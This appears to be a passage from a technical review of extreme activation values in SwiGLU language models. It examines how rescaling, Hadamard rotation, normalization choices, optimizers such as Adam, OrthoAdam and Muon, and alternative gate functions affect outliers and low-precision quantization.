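| Largest RMSNorm factors | 81.03 | 87.54 | 64.63 |

Guessing would score about 50 percent on PIQA and StrategyQA, which have two possible answers, and about 25 percent on ARC-Challenge, which usually has four. Masking the largest activations therefore reduced the model almost to guessing, even though it left intact many of the smaller coordinates that describe the token. On these benchmarks, the model clearly needs something other than the first token's content. The questions rarely depend on their first token, though, so its content could still matter in other tasks.

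Shi and colleagues instead argue that masking by RMSNorm factor weakens a direction that has become too rigid, and that this consistently improves performance. But if their mask had removed the massive activation, it should have done as much damage as masking the largest activations. The gains are also small, and when comparing methods, they chose the best masking share separately for each benchmark. The StrategyQA result is ambiguous because their other tables give an unmasked score of 64.15, which would turn a small loss into a small gain. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, adding the mask after fine-tuning slightly lowered all five scores.

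The 100 percent row is more informative. Removing the first token's entire input to these attention layers severely degraded an already trained model, but fine-tuning with the same mask brought the average back to within about two points of normal. The model relies on this token because of how it was trained, and relatively little further training can largely remove that reliance.

### What the units contribute on ordinary tokens

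A unit that produces a massive activation on the first token could still carry information about content on all the other tokens. Unit 7003 in Llama-7B seems to do something necessary on ordinary tokens, since restoring the massive activation repaired only part of the damage from setting the unit's super weight to zero.

A fix for the repeated-word problem suggests that this contribution doesn't need to vary. Yona and colleagues took a first-token unit's value on the second token of a text and used it for all later tokens, leaving the first token unchanged. When they tested three models on five benchmarks each, scores changed by between −1.83 and +0.97 percentage points. In Llama-7B, where 7003 is the only unit they list, four of the five scores changed by less than 0.3 points.

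Both results make sense if unit 7003 adds a small, nearly constant amount to ordinary tokens and later layers depend on it. Setting the weight to zero removes that amount, while the repair roughly preserves it. Other explanations are possible, because the published code for Llama 2 fixes the unit's value reading but not its gate reading, so the unit's output still varies somewhat, and multiple-choice benchmarks could miss a subtle loss.

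### An outlier unit with a large gate reading on most tokens

The outlier channel where Fishman and colleagues observed alignment doesn't obviously fit this pattern. Its gate reading exceeded 1 in magnitude on about 99 percent of tokens, whereas massive activations occur on only a couple of tokens per text.

The two facts are compatible if most of those gate readings were negative. Suppose a unit's gate and value rows are identical, and both readings are −5 on ordinary tokens and 20 on the first token. The unit's output is then about 0.17 on ordinary tokens and 400 on the first. Every gate reading has a magnitude well above 1, but only the first token produces an extreme output. The published histogram combines positive and negative readings, so we can't tell from it whether most were negative.

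It does suggest that ordinary tokens have something in common along the gate row. If their normalized vectors pointed in random directions, the gate readings would follow a Gaussian distribution centred on zero, and the row would need a length of about 80 to keep 99 percent of them above 1 in magnitude. With a common initialization (a standard deviation of 0.02 per weight), a row of 4,096 weights starts with a length of only 1.3. More likely, a shared component of the inputs pushes the reading away from zero. If it pushes the reading up, the gate is open for nearly all tokens, unlike that of a unit that responds only to first tokens.

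Timing gives some reason to think the units are different. The 7-billion-parameter model that Sun and colleagues trained had massive activations after 100 billion tokens, before the steep rise in alignment that Fishman and colleagues saw in a model of the same size. The outliers that disrupted Fishman and colleagues' FP8 training were also sporadic. A massive activation on the first token of every text would appear in every training step, and a scale based on recent maximum values should adapt to it. But the two models had different training data and schedules, and the activation of a first-token unit could also fluctuate in size.

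However, the units that produce massive activations in Llama 2 7B also have aligned gate and value rows. Neither paper shows whether the two groups are the same. Fishman and colleagues do not report which tokens produced the extreme values in their channel, and Sun and colleagues do not report the gate readings of individual units on ordinary tokens. Recording the gate and value readings of units 7890 and 10411 on ordinary text would answer much of the question.

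### Possible cases of content

The closest known example of content-dependent outlier channels is in StepFun's mixture-of-experts model. Its extreme values occurred on the first token of certain frequent two-token sequences, so the token's identity clearly mattered. A unit could be detecting a particular phrase, but StepFun's developers did not determine what each unit responds to or test whether changing a unit affects predictions about the phrase.

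According to an analysis of vision-language models cited in *BOS Summary* (2026), attention sinks encode structured, global information that influences the model's output. This claim is about a sink token's whole vector, so the information could be spread over many small coordinates, or reach the token through attention, without any outlier channel representing it.

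## What remains of the outliers when the hidden layer is rescaled or rotated?

Two operations can shrink a hidden unit's extreme value without changing what the model computes. Rescaling divides the unit's value row by a number and multiplies its down column by the same number. Rotation mixes all the hidden units just before the down projection, which then undoes the mixing. Engineers use both operations to make quantization easier. The operations also help separate facts about the model from facts about how its weights are written down.

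### Which measurements survive rescaling

Rescaling can turn a hidden value of 1,000 into 10. If $u_i$ is the value of unit $i$, $D_i$ its down column and $c$ any non-zero factor, then

$$(c\,u_i)\,\frac{D_i}{c} = u_i D_i ,$$

so the unit adds exactly the same vector to the layer's output as before. The size of a hidden value is therefore partly a convention.

Rescaling a hidden unit does not change the ratios between its values on different tokens. If a unit is 1,000 on one token and 1 on 1,999 others, it stays 1,000 times larger on that token whatever the scale, and its kurtosis across tokens stays at about 1,990. Rescaling can change how different units compare on the same token. For example, a token with the hidden values 1,000, 1, 1 and 1 has a kurtosis of 4 across its four units, but dividing the first unit's value row by 1,000 makes all four values equal and lowers the kurtosis to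 1.

| Measurement | Does rescaling single units change it? |
|---|---|
| Largest hidden value | Yes |
| Ranking of units by the size of their values | Yes |
| Kurtosis across the units of one token | Yes |
| Kurtosis of one unit across tokens | No |
| Gate reading | No |
| Cosine between gate and value rows | No, apart from its sign |
| Length of the vector a unit adds to the output | No |

Several earlier findings depend on the scale the hidden units happened to have after training, including Hernández-Cano and colleagues' kurtosis figures and Jiang and colleagues' ranking of units. The evidence that one to three units produce a massive activation is more robust, because Mao and colleagues included the length of the down column in their coefficients and Yona and colleagues ranked units by the length of the vector each one adds.

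Rescaling every unit before measuring, so that its down column has length 1, would make the other measurements comparable too. Each hidden value would then equal the length of the unit's contribution, up to sign.

Clamps on the value readings, such as those in gpt-oss and DeepSeek-V4, remove the freedom to rescale. If a layer clamps value readings at 10, dividing a value row by 100 changes which readings reach the limit, and so changes what the layer computes. But a clamp does not by itself limit how much a unit adds to the output, because the unit's down column can be longer. A hidden value of 100 with a down column of length 10 adds as much as a hidden value of 1,000 with a column of length 1.

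### Smooth-SwiGLU

Fishman and colleagues used rescaling to repair the FP8 training run that had diverged after 200 billion tokens. Their Smooth-SwiGLU layer gives each hidden unit its own scale $s_i$ and computes the unit's value as

$$\frac{1}{s_i}\;Q\Big(s_i\,\big(\hat v_i^\top Q(x)\big)\,\text{Swish}\big(\hat g_i^\top Q(x)\big)\Big),$$

where $Q$ rounds to FP8, and $\hat v_i$ and $\hat g_i$ are the rounded value and gate rows. Without the outer rounding, $s_i$ and $1/s_i$ would cancel exactly.

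The program finds the largest value of every unit in parallel and derives each unit's scale $s_i$ from that value. If a unit's largest value is 4,480, a scale of 0.1 would bring it down to 448, the maximum in FP8.

Rescaling a hidden unit doesn't change the ratios between its values on different tokens. If a scaled unit is 448 on one token and 0.45 on the others, 8-bit integers would need steps of 3.5 and would round 0.45 to zero. FP8 represents both numbers with similar relative precision. Separate scales for hidden units therefore work better with FP8 than with 8-bit integers.

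The 7-billion-parameter model trained this way matched the 16-bit one:

| Training setup | Perplexity on Wikipedia text | HellaSwag accuracy | Speed gain over 16-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 5.59 | 68.3% | none |
| FP8, hidden values kept in 16 bits | 5.56 | 68.0% | 27% |
| FP8 with Smooth-SwiGLU | 5.55 | 68.4% | 34% |
| Plain FP8 | diverged | diverged | 37% |

In the Smooth-SwiGLU run, the perplexity and accuracy come from a model that also stored the Adam optimizer's running averages in FP8.

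These results show that the repair works, but not exactly why. Smooth-SwiGLU gives each unit its own scale, and it also appears to compute these scales from current values, whereas the failed run used values from recent steps. A single scale for the whole layer, computed from current values, might also have prevented the overflow. Fishman and colleagues consider scaling from current values often too slow, because it needs several passes over the data.

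After training, one can multiply each value row by $s_i$ and divide the matching down column by $s_i$, so the method adds no computation when the model runs. The unit that needed a scale of 0.1 then has a down column ten times longer than before. *DFRot* (2024), a paper on quantization, describes this as a general limit of rescaling, which moves outliers from the activations into the weights without eliminating them.

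### How weight decay settles the scale

Weight decay tends to bring a unit's value row and down column to equal lengths, and the symmetry itself helps to explain how. Since rescaling leaves the loss $L$ unchanged, the derivative of the loss with respect to $c$ is zero. For a unit with value row $v_i$, this gives

$$v_i^\top \frac{\partial L}{\partial v_i} = D_i^\top \frac{\partial L}{\partial D_i}.$$

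Under gradient descent with very small steps, the squared lengths of the two vectors change at the same rate, so the difference between the squared lengths stays constant.

Weight decay shrinks this difference. Suppose the value row has length 10, the down column has length 0.1, and the loss is lowest when their product is 1. If decay halves both lengths, they become 5 and 0.05, and the difference of their squares falls from about 100 to about 25. Gradient descent then restores the product while preserving the new difference, which gives lengths of about 5.0 and 0.2. The ratio between the lengths has fallen from 100 to about 25, and repeating the process brings it towards 1.

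Kim (2026) points out in *Same Function, Different Trajectory* that a decay step in AdamW multiplies both parts by the same factor, so their ratio doesn't change until the gradients act.

AdamW also generally settles at a different ratio. At rest, as derived earlier for the gate and value rows, the average gradient of each weight is roughly proportional to the weight times its typical gradient size $s$. (This $s$ is unrelated to the scale in Smooth-SwiGLU.) Inserting this into the equation above gives

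$$\sum_j s_j\, v_{ij}^2 \approx \sum_k s_k\, D_{ki}^2 .$$

If the typical gradient is four times larger in the value row than in the down column, the down column ends up twice as long as the value row. AdamW therefore also favours one scale, but the two lengths are equal only in a special case. Reaching that scale can take a long time because weight decay acts slowly at common settings.

### The same function can train differently

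Rescaling a hidden unit doesn't change the output of a finished model, but it does affect further training. If a value row is multiplied by 100 and its down column is divided by 100, the row's gradient becomes 100 times smaller. Adam divides each gradient by its typical size, so the row still moves by about the same absolute amount as before. Since the row is now 100 times longer, its relative change is 100 times smaller, while that of the shortened down column is 100 times larger.

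Kim illustrates the effect with a model whose output is the product of its two weights, $a$ and $b$, and whose loss is half the squared output. The starting points $(1, 1)$ and $(100, 0.01)$ both give an output of 1. With a learning rate of 0.001, the first Adam step subtracts 0.001 from each weight. The output becomes 0.998 for the first starting point and 0.900 for the second.

Kim proves that this mismatch is general. Gradient descent, AdamW and Lion (an optimizer that uses only the sign of each update) all fail to keep two rescaled copies of a model equivalent under a shared learning rate. AdamW would keep them equivalent only with separate settings for each rescaled weight. A weight made 100 times larger would need a learning rate 100 times larger and a decay strength 100 times smaller.

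The practical test used a SwiGLU model with 123.8 million parameters. Kim trained it for 10,000 steps, reset the optimizer and continued from copies of the checkpoint for another 5,000 steps. In some copies, Kim had rescaled pairs of matrices by a factor that grew by 22 percent with each layer. This edit changed the validation loss by less than 0.0001. The final perplexities, averaged over seven random seeds, were:

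| Continued from | Final perplexity |
|---|---|
| Original checkpoint | 20.84 |
| Rescaled checkpoint | 24.62 |
| Rescaled checkpoint, with regular rebalancing of each pair | 20.85 |

Rebalancing makes the two matrices of a pair equally large without changing the function, and here it removed almost all of the damage.

Kim rescaled whole matrices, including the query-key and value-output pairs in attention as well as the value and down projections in the SwiGLU layers, so the result does not show how sensitive a single outlier channel is or how much of the damage came from the SwiGLU layers. The result also does not suggest that ordinary training produces a bad scale. In a smaller SwiGLU model that had not been rescaled, rebalancing changed perplexity by only 0.02, about the same as the variation between seeds.

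Smooth-SwiGLU avoids the problem because it applies its scales around the stored weights without changing them. Apart from rounding, the optimizer receives the same gradients as in an ordinary SwiGLU layer. Folding the scales into the weights and then continuing training would bring the problem back.

### Spreading one value over 4,096 units

Rescaling changes the unit of length along each hidden axis, while rotation replaces the axes themselves. The usual choice is a Hadamard matrix, whose entries all have the same size and whose rows are perpendicular. The smallest is

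$$H_2 = \frac{1}{\sqrt 2}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1\end{pmatrix},$$

and four copies of one such matrix, with the last copy's signs flipped and everything divided by $\sqrt 2$, make the next larger one.

With 4,096 hidden units, every entry of the normalized Hadamard matrix is $1/64$ or $-1/64$. If one unit has a value of 1,000 and all others are zero, every rotated value is about 15.6 or −15.6. Kurtosis about zero falls from 4,096, its maximum, to 1, its minimum. This works whichever unit is extreme, so there is no need to find the outlier channels first.

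On a real token the other units carry information too. Suppose they follow a Gaussian distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the token has its own quantization scale. The table gives the approximate typical error that rounding causes in one of these units, after undoing the rotation where there is one:

| Largest hidden value | Number format | Error without rotation | Error with rotation |
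|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8-bit integers | 0.23 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 4-bit integers | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| 1,000 | 8-bit integers | 1.0 | 0.04 |
| 1,000 | 4-bit integers | 1.0 | 0.8 |

An error of 1.0 means that rounding has erased the ordinary values. Rotation preserves them in most of these cases, but it helps little when the largest value is 1,000 and only 4 bits are available, because the rotated values of about 15.6 then require rounding steps of nearly 3.

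Rotation cannot change the length of a token's hidden vector, so a spike token remains unusual compared with other tokens. Suppose the unit that is extreme on one token in 2,000 has Gaussian values on the rest, and all other units are Gaussian on every token. Before rotation, this unit has a kurtosis of about 1,990 across tokens, and the others have a kurtosis of about 3. After rotation, all 4,096 units have a kurtosis of about 27, because the outlier is now spread across them as a mild excess on the same token.

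### Why the rotation happens while the model runs

*QuaRot* (Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues, 2024) and *SpinQuant* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) established this method for quantizing activations. Both also rotate the residual stream, which adds no computation while the model runs because the neighbouring weight matrices can absorb that rotation.

The gate and value projections cannot absorb a rotation of the hidden layer, because rotating their outputs does not rotate the product. The program therefore has to compute the hidden vector $u$ first and rotate it afterwards. Only the inverse rotation can go into the weights:

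$$W_{\text{down}}\,u = \big(W_{\text{down}}H^\top\big)\,(H u).$$

The program rounds $Hu$ and the combined matrix in the first bracket. When the extreme values lie on a few hidden units, both are easier to quantize than the originals.

Multiplying by an arbitrary $4{,}096 \times 4{,}096$ matrix would take almost 17 million multiplications per token. A Hadamard matrix has a repeating structure that reduces this to about 49,000 additions and subtractions. SpinQuant therefore learns the rotations that the weights can absorb but uses Hadamard matrices for the rotations that run online. Its online rotations increased the time per token for LLaMA-3 8B on a laptop processor from 58.9 to 63.9 milliseconds.

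The gate and value rows still produce the extreme value in a rotated model. The program holds it in higher precision, then applies the rotation, which spreads it across channels before rounding.

### How much the hidden rotation helps

QuaRot quantized LLaMA-2-7B's weights, activations and stored attention keys and values to 4 bits with a perplexity of 6.10, compared with 5.47 for the unquantized model. SmoothQuant, which is based on rescaling, had a perplexity of 83.12. Part of this gap comes from how the two methods rounded the weights, but QuaRot still achieved 8.37 with simple rounding. QuaRot's results combine the effects of all its rotations, including those in the residual stream and attention as well as the hidden layer.

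SpinQuant comes closer to isolating the hidden layer. Liu and colleagues quantized weights and activations to 4 bits, with and without the rotations that run online:

| Model | Unquantized perplexity | Absorbed rotations only | With online rotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 5.5 | 9.2 | 5.9 |
| LLaMA-2-70B | 3.3 | 7.3 | 3.8 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 13.4 | 48.4 | 15.3 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 6.1 | 18.6 | 7.1 |
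| Mistral-7B | 5.4 | 13.4 | 5.7 |

The online rotations removed about 80 to 95 percent of the remaining added loss. One of them acts on attention's queries and keys, but it cancels out unless the program also quantizes the stored keys, which it did not do here. So the gain should come almost entirely from rotating the hidden layer.

SpinQuant also relearned its other rotations in each setup, which could have contributed. But when the rotations were random instead of learned, adding the online rotations still raised LLaMA-3-8B's average accuracy from 49.5 to 64.2 percent. Mistral-7B gained only 1.3 points in that test, but its two scores exactly match another row of the same table and may have been copied by mistake.

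With 8-bit activations, the hidden rotation hardly mattered. The perplexity of LLaMA-3-8B was 6.7 without it and 6.5 with it.

A 2026 test seems at first to contradict the 4-bit results. In *Depth Registers Unlock W4A4 on SwiGLU*, Liu applied both rescaling and rotation to the small model used for the 4-bit error decomposition:

| 4-bit method | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Plain rounding | 1,727 |
| SmoothQuant | 57.6 |
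| Separate rotation for the input of each matrix | 25.5 |
| Full QuaRot, with online rotation of the hidden layer | 26.0 |
| No quantization | 23.7 |

Liu treats the comparison between the two rotation methods as a test of what the hidden rotation adds. Full QuaRot did slightly worse and left a gap of about two points, so Liu concludes that rotation does not remove the problem of extreme products in the hidden layer.

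However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of rotating the hidden layer. Liu describes the simpler method as rotating the input of every matrix. That would include the down projection, whose input is the hidden layer, so both methods would rotate it.

Other figures from the same model suggest that rotation helped in the hidden layer. In the error decomposition, which used no rotation, quantizing only attention's output matrix and the down projection raised perplexity to 31.3. With rotation, perplexity was only about 26 even with every matrix in 4 bits. Rotation therefore almost certainly removed most of the error from these two kinds of matrices. Liu found that the down projection mattered far more than attention's output matrix, so most of the improvement probably came from the hidden layer.

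The remaining gap need not come from outliers. Even in a Gaussian vector with 4,096 entries, the largest entry is usually near 3.6 standard deviations. Storing that vector as 4-bit integers requires steps of about 0.5 standard deviations, which causes a typical error of 0.15 standard deviations. Liu's results also come from a single training run.

### What a successful rotation says about the axes

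The success of these rotations shows that the extreme values lie on or near the hidden axes. A random rotation does not change the distribution of values in a vector with no preferred axes, such as one with independent Gaussian entries. A large component spread over all the units would not have looked like an outlier before the rotation, and an unlucky rotation could concentrate it on one axis.

This test doesn't show whether the values come from the architecture or from training, because a SwiGLU layer with random weights also passes it, though with smaller numbers.

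The same test is more informative in the residual stream, where the architecture leaves the choice of axes nearly arbitrary. Liu and colleagues found that rotation lowered kurtosis there from above 200 in many layers to about 3, which suggests that training aligned the outliers with the axes.

Comparing the hidden layer before and after training would help separate the two causes, but the columns of the down-projection matrix would need to have length 1 in both versions. Otherwise, differences in scale between units could produce much of the gap.

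## Do the activation function, the optimizer or the task create the outliers?

The extreme values could come from SwiGLU's multiplication, from the optimizer, or from something the model has to do to predict text. Training the same model several times and changing one thing at a time can separate these causes. Sun and colleagues did this with a Llama-style model of 7 billion parameters, training each version on 100 billion tokens. They then measured its perplexity and the largest value in its residual stream:

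| Change to the model | Perplexity | Largest residual value |
|---|---|---|
| None (SwiGLU) | 10.1 | 3,818 |
| GELU feed-forward layers | 10.1 | 3,369 |
| One linear map in place of each feed-forward layer | 12.5 | 688 |
| Attention layers in place of feed-forward layers | 10.8 | 637 |
| Extra normalization of each layer's output | 9.8 | 520 |
| DynamicTanh in place of RMSNorm | 10.0 | 153 |
| No weight decay | 10.4 | 12,275 |

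Massive activations don't require SwiGLU. The GELU version has no gate, yet it predicted text equally well and its largest value was only 12 percent smaller. Changing ordinary training settings had a larger effect. Halving the learning rate lowered the SwiGLU model's largest value to 2,251, and training on twice as many tokens lowered it to 1,848.

The linear and attention-only versions had much smaller values, but they predicted text less well, so they are weaker comparisons. Sun and colleagues found that these versions build up their large values gradually over many layers, whereas SwiGLU and GELU layers can produce them in one step.

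Changing the normalization had a large effect without raising perplexity. The extra normalization rescales each layer's output before adding it to the residual stream, which makes it hard for one layer to add a value in the thousands. DynamicTanh squashes each coordinate separately with tanh. Since tanh(5) and tanh(500) are both almost exactly 1, growing from 5 to 500 barely changes a coordinate's output. A large coordinate also can't shrink the token's other coordinates, as a massive activation does under RMSNorm.

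### The same residual value can come from very different hidden values

These measurements were all taken in the residual stream, so they don't show how large the hidden values were. A rough calculation suggests that the size of those values could differ greatly between SwiGLU and GELU.

Suppose one hidden unit has to add 3,600 to one residual coordinate. The normalized input has length 64, as it would with 4,096 residual coordinates, and the unit's input rows point in the same direction as the input. A GELU unit with an input row of length $a$ and a down weight of $c$ adds about $64ac$. The smallest weights that give 3,600 are $a = c = 7.5$, which make the hidden value 480. A SwiGLU unit multiplies two projections of the input, so it adds about $64^2abc$, where $b$ is the length of the second input row. The smallest weights that give 3,600 are then all about 0.96, which make the hidden value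 about 3,760.

The residual value is the same, but the SwiGLU unit's hidden value is nearly eight times larger. A GELU layer could also split the output among ten units, reducing each hidden value to about 150, without increasing its total squared weight. In a SwiGLU layer, an L2 penalty discourages this split.

This would explain why Yang and colleagues found extreme hidden values only in gated models. SwiGLU is probably not the root cause of massive activations, but it may well be why they involve such extreme hidden values. Recording the input to the down projection in the SwiGLU and GELU versions would test this directly.

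### Why removing weight decay makes the spikes larger

Fishman and colleagues argue that an L2 penalty produces outliers by aligning gate and value rows. Weight decay can also keep those rows short, which makes outliers smaller. This second effect could explain why the largest residual value in the run without weight decay was more than three times that of the baseline, even if their argument is correct.

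Suppose one unit with aligned gate and value rows produces the massive activation. The activation would rise from 3,818 to 12,275 if the gate row, the value row and the down column each grew 48 percent longer. If the two rows also became perpendicular, the unit's maximum output would halve, and all three lengths would have to grow by 86 percent instead. Growth of either size is plausible when nothing shrinks the weights, so the larger activation doesn't show whether the rows aligned.

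The loss may also do little to limit the spike. Once a massive activation dominates a token's vector, RMSNorm gives nearly the same output whether the value is 4,000 or 12,000. Sun and colleagues note that further growth then adds less and less to attention sinks.

The alignment theorem makes no prediction for this run, because its proof divides by the strength of the penalty, which is zero here.

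### Does the model need massive activations for its task?

Since massive activations help heads to discard surplus attention, a model might stop producing them if it had another way to switch heads off. Sun and colleagues tested this with gated attention, which multiplies the output of each head by a factor. They also changed the prediction task by computing the loss only at later positions in the text. The sink ratio in the table measures how common attention sinks are:

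| Version | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest residual value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Head gates computed from the token's current vector | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
| Head gates that ignore the input | 10.1 | 41.3% | 1,884 |
| Loss only at positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |
| Loss only at positions 2,048 to 4,096 | 10.6 | 1.2% | 7,193 |

A gate that depends on the current token almost eliminated both sinks and massive activations without affecting perplexity. A gate that ignores the input can't switch a head off for some tokens and on for others, and it left the sinks nearly intact. This supports the view that massive activations partly make up for attention having no built-in way to switch a head off.

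This can't be the whole explanation, because when the loss excluded the first 1,024 positions, sinks became much rarer but the largest residual value increased tenfold. Sun and colleagues conclude that models learn sinks mainly to help with predictions from short contexts. That would explain why sinks became rarer, but not why the largest residual value increased.

One possible reason is that the loss in these runs ignores the model's prediction at the first token. Leaving a massive activation there uncancelled in late layers then doesn't directly raise the loss, so a larger one might do little harm. But this doesn't explain why the spike was much smaller when the loss began at position 2,048.

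### The case against Adam

Elhage and colleagues provisionally blamed the Adam optimizer for outliers on the residual axes after ruling out other explanations.

They first made the model's normalization independent of the axes, but the residual outliers persisted. Then they trained a model that applied a fixed random rotation whenever a layer read from the residual stream and reversed it whenever a layer wrote to the stream, so the layers worked in different axes from those in which the stream stored its values. The outliers appeared in the layers' axes, while the kurtosis of the stored values was almost exactly 3.

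In another model, every read and write had a different rotation, and even the vectors entering the feed-forward layers had only slightly heavy tails. This suggests that strong outliers develop when many layers share the same axes. Both models predicted text about as well as an ordinary one, so training can succeed without the usual axes.

Adam was the strongest remaining operation that depended on the axes. It changes the weights differently depending on which axes we use to describe them. For example, suppose the gradient of two weights is $(3, 1)$. Plain gradient descent, or SGD, changes the weights along $(3, 1)$ whichever axes we use. Adam's first step divides each entry by its own size, so it changes them along $(1, 1)$. If we turn the axes by 45 degrees, the same gradient becomes $(2.83, -1.41)$ and Adam's step becomes $(1, -1)$, which points along $(1, 0)$ in the original axes.

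Elhage and colleagues say that this doesn't prove that Adam is responsible. In *From Attention to Activation*, Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024) tested the idea by training 130-million-parameter GPT-2 models with different optimizers. They also designed OrthoAdam, which rotates each gradient with a fixed random matrix, computes Adam's step in the new axes and rotates the step back.

Some of their models used a modified softmax, which adds 1 to the denominator of the attention weights. This lets a head's weights sum to less than one, so the head can attend to almost nothing. In the table, kurtosis is that of the residual stream, and "one factor" means that the normalization has a single learned factor for all coordinates:

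| Optimizer | Softmax | Normalization | Perplexity | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | Modified | One factor | 26.6 | 140.0 |
| RMSProp | Modified | One factor | 27.4 | 70.5 |
| SGD with momentum | Modified | One factor | 25.3 | 5.0 |
| SGD without momentum | Modified | One factor | 33.4 | 3.2 |
| OrthoAdam | Modified | One factor | 26.8 | 3.0 |
| OrthoAdam | Ordinary | One factor | 27.3 | 323.0 |
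| OrthoAdam | Modified | One factor per coordinate | 26.7 | 380.9 |

RMSProp, which also scales each weight's step separately, produced high kurtosis too. SGD with momentum produced almost no residual outliers and reached a lower perplexity than Adam, but it needed eight times as many training steps. *S2D* (2026) cites another comparison in which Adam raised excess kurtosis above 100 and SGD kept it much lower.

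Kaul and colleagues conclude that adaptive optimizers are the primary cause, but the last two rows suggest a more complicated explanation. The per-coordinate factors in the last row give the residual axes a special role again, so high kurtosis is unsurprising there. The model with the ordinary softmax is harder to explain. Neither its optimizer nor its normalization singles out residual coordinates, so by the argument against Adam its kurtosis should be near 3, but it is 323.

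In longer training runs, Kaul and colleagues measured kurtosis separately for the first token and for later tokens. With the ordinary softmax, switching from Adam to OrthoAdam reduced average kurtosis from 141.5 to 20.2 on later tokens, but only from 514.9 to 446.4 on the first token. Adam may therefore be mainly responsible for residual coordinates that are large on many tokens, while massive activations on the first token may depend more on attention.

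Combining OrthoAdam with the modified softmax removed most of the large values instead of spreading them across coordinates. In a 350-million-parameter GPT-2 model with 1,024 residual coordinates, the combination reduced the first token's average maximum from 40,196 to 388 and its kurtosis to 3.1, close to that of a Gaussian. A Gaussian vector with 1,024 entries and a largest value of 388 has a length below 4,000, whereas the original vector must have had a length of at least 40,196.

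### Would a different optimizer remove the hidden outliers?

Even if changing the optimizer removes outliers from the residual stream, it may not remove them from the hidden layer, where multiplying the gate and value readings fixes the axes regardless of the optimizer.

SGD might even concentrate more of the output in a single unit than Adam does. Suppose two SwiGLU units share a task, and the three weight vectors have length 2 in the first unit and length 1 in the second. The gradient for each length is then four times larger in the first unit, so under SGD its lengths grow twice as fast in relative terms. Adam would take roughly equal steps in both units, which would shrink the ratio between their lengths.

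Kaul and colleagues measured kurtosis only in the residual stream, but they also trained a small Llama 2 model, which uses SwiGLU. Their quantization tests give an indirect hint about its hidden layer. They stored the weights and inputs of all linear layers as 8-bit integers, with one scale for each whole group, and measured how much perplexity rose:

| Model with 130 million parameters | Adam, ordinary softmax | OrthoAdam, modified softmax |
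|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | +5.42 | +0.32 |
| Llama 2 | +7.07 | +2.80 |

The new training method nearly eliminated the damage in GPT-2, but Llama 2 still lost 2.80 points. Residual outliers probably aren't the reason, because the two models had similarly low residual kurtosis after the change. Hidden outliers in Llama 2's SwiGLU layers would explain the remaining damage, but this evidence is only suggestive because other differences between the two architectures could also contribute.

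Later experiments have mostly used Muon, an optimizer that adjusts the update to each weight matrix so that it has about the same strength in every direction. Like SGD, it has no preferred coordinate axes. *Survey of Optimizers* (2026) describes Outlier-Safe Pre-Training, which combines Muon with single-factor normalization and an extra projection of the embeddings. A 1.4-billion-parameter model trained this way on a trillion tokens kept much more of its quality when quantized to 4 bits than one trained with Adam. The survey notes that this comparison doesn't separate the effect of the optimizer from that of the architectural changes.

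Comparisons of optimizers give mixed results. *Advancing Model Refinement* (2026) reports that models optimized with Muon had slightly lower activation kurtosis than Adam models on four benchmarks, and that quantization harmed the Muon models less on six of eight.

Vlassis, Ashkboos and colleagues (2025) compared six optimizers in *Beyond Outliers*. Near the end of the model, Muon produced the lowest ratio of largest to median value and Shampoo produced the highest. They then took models with equal loss and quantized them to 4 bits. At 1.5 billion parameters, average accuracy on three benchmarks was 63.9 percent with Shampoo, 62.5 percent with AdamW and 47.8 percent with Muon.

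The optimizer with the smallest outliers by this measure therefore did worst, and the one with the largest did best. Vlassis and colleagues explain that measuring one layer doesn't show how rounding errors build up through the others. Their models also used an ungated activation function, and they measured outliers near the final output, so the comparison doesn't show how Muon affects SwiGLU's hidden units. Testing that would require training the same SwiGLU model with each optimizer and recording the hidden values separately for each unit.

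### A quadratic activation without severe outliers

Hernández-Cano and colleagues measured the hidden layer of their redesigned model, which uses xIELU instead of SwiGLU. xIELU is an ungated function that grows quadratically for large positive inputs, so each unit grows like a SwiGLU unit whose gate and value rows are permanently aligned. If quadratic growth and alignment were enough to produce severe outliers, this model should have had them.

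They extended its training to 420 billion tokens, about twice as many as Fishman and colleagues' FP8 run had processed when it diverged. Training remained smooth, and kurtosis stayed far below that of the Llama-style model. They conclude that quadratic growth after late alignment can't fully explain why FP8 training fails.

The redesign also normalizes each layer's output instead of its input and adds normalization to attention. Sun and colleagues' results suggest that these changes remove much of the benefit of a massive activation. Training may therefore never drive a unit to extreme values, even if the unit can grow quadratically. Testing xIELU in an otherwise ordinary Llama model could separate the effect of the activation function from that of the normalization changes.

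### Gates that stop growing

Other researchers kept the product of gate and value but changed the gate function. Jiang and colleagues proposed PowLU, which replaces Swish for a positive gate reading $z$ with

$$f(z) = \frac{z^{\,3/(\sqrt z + 1)}}{1+e^{-z}} .$$

This function rises to about 5.3 when $z$ is near 13 and then slowly falls. A unit whose gate and value readings are both 100 would have a hidden value of 10,000 with SwiGLU but only about 350 with PowLU. The value reading has no limit, so large hidden values are still possible but much harder to produce.

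In a small mixture-of-experts model, PowLU had a training loss of 1.912, compared with 1.910 for SwiGLU. In a model with 7.9 billion parameters, trained on 600 billion tokens, PowLU scored higher than SwiGLU on 14 of 17 benchmarks. In a model with 124 billion parameters, trained on 800 billion tokens, it scored higher on 12. Many of the differences are small, but there is no sign that PowLU's slower growth made the models worse.

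Jiang and colleagues measured outliers in the hidden units, at the input to the down projection. Their plots show a narrower range of values with PowLU and fewer units with exceptionally large norms, but they don't give a numerical size for the outliers. As with a clamp, longer down columns could make up for smaller hidden values, so the plots don't show how much each unit contributes to the output.

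They also tested PowLU during a large FP8 training run that had sudden jumps in its loss after about 76,200 steps. They switched the partly trained SwiGLU model to PowLU, and the jumps didn't appear. Switching to a clamped SwiGLU only delayed them. Ordinary SwiGLU was stable in 16-bit training, so the jumps seem to depend on the number format as well as the activation function.

*Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* describes a more extreme change called MemGLU, whose gate is

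$$f(z) = c_0 \tanh(z)\,\text{sech}(z).$$

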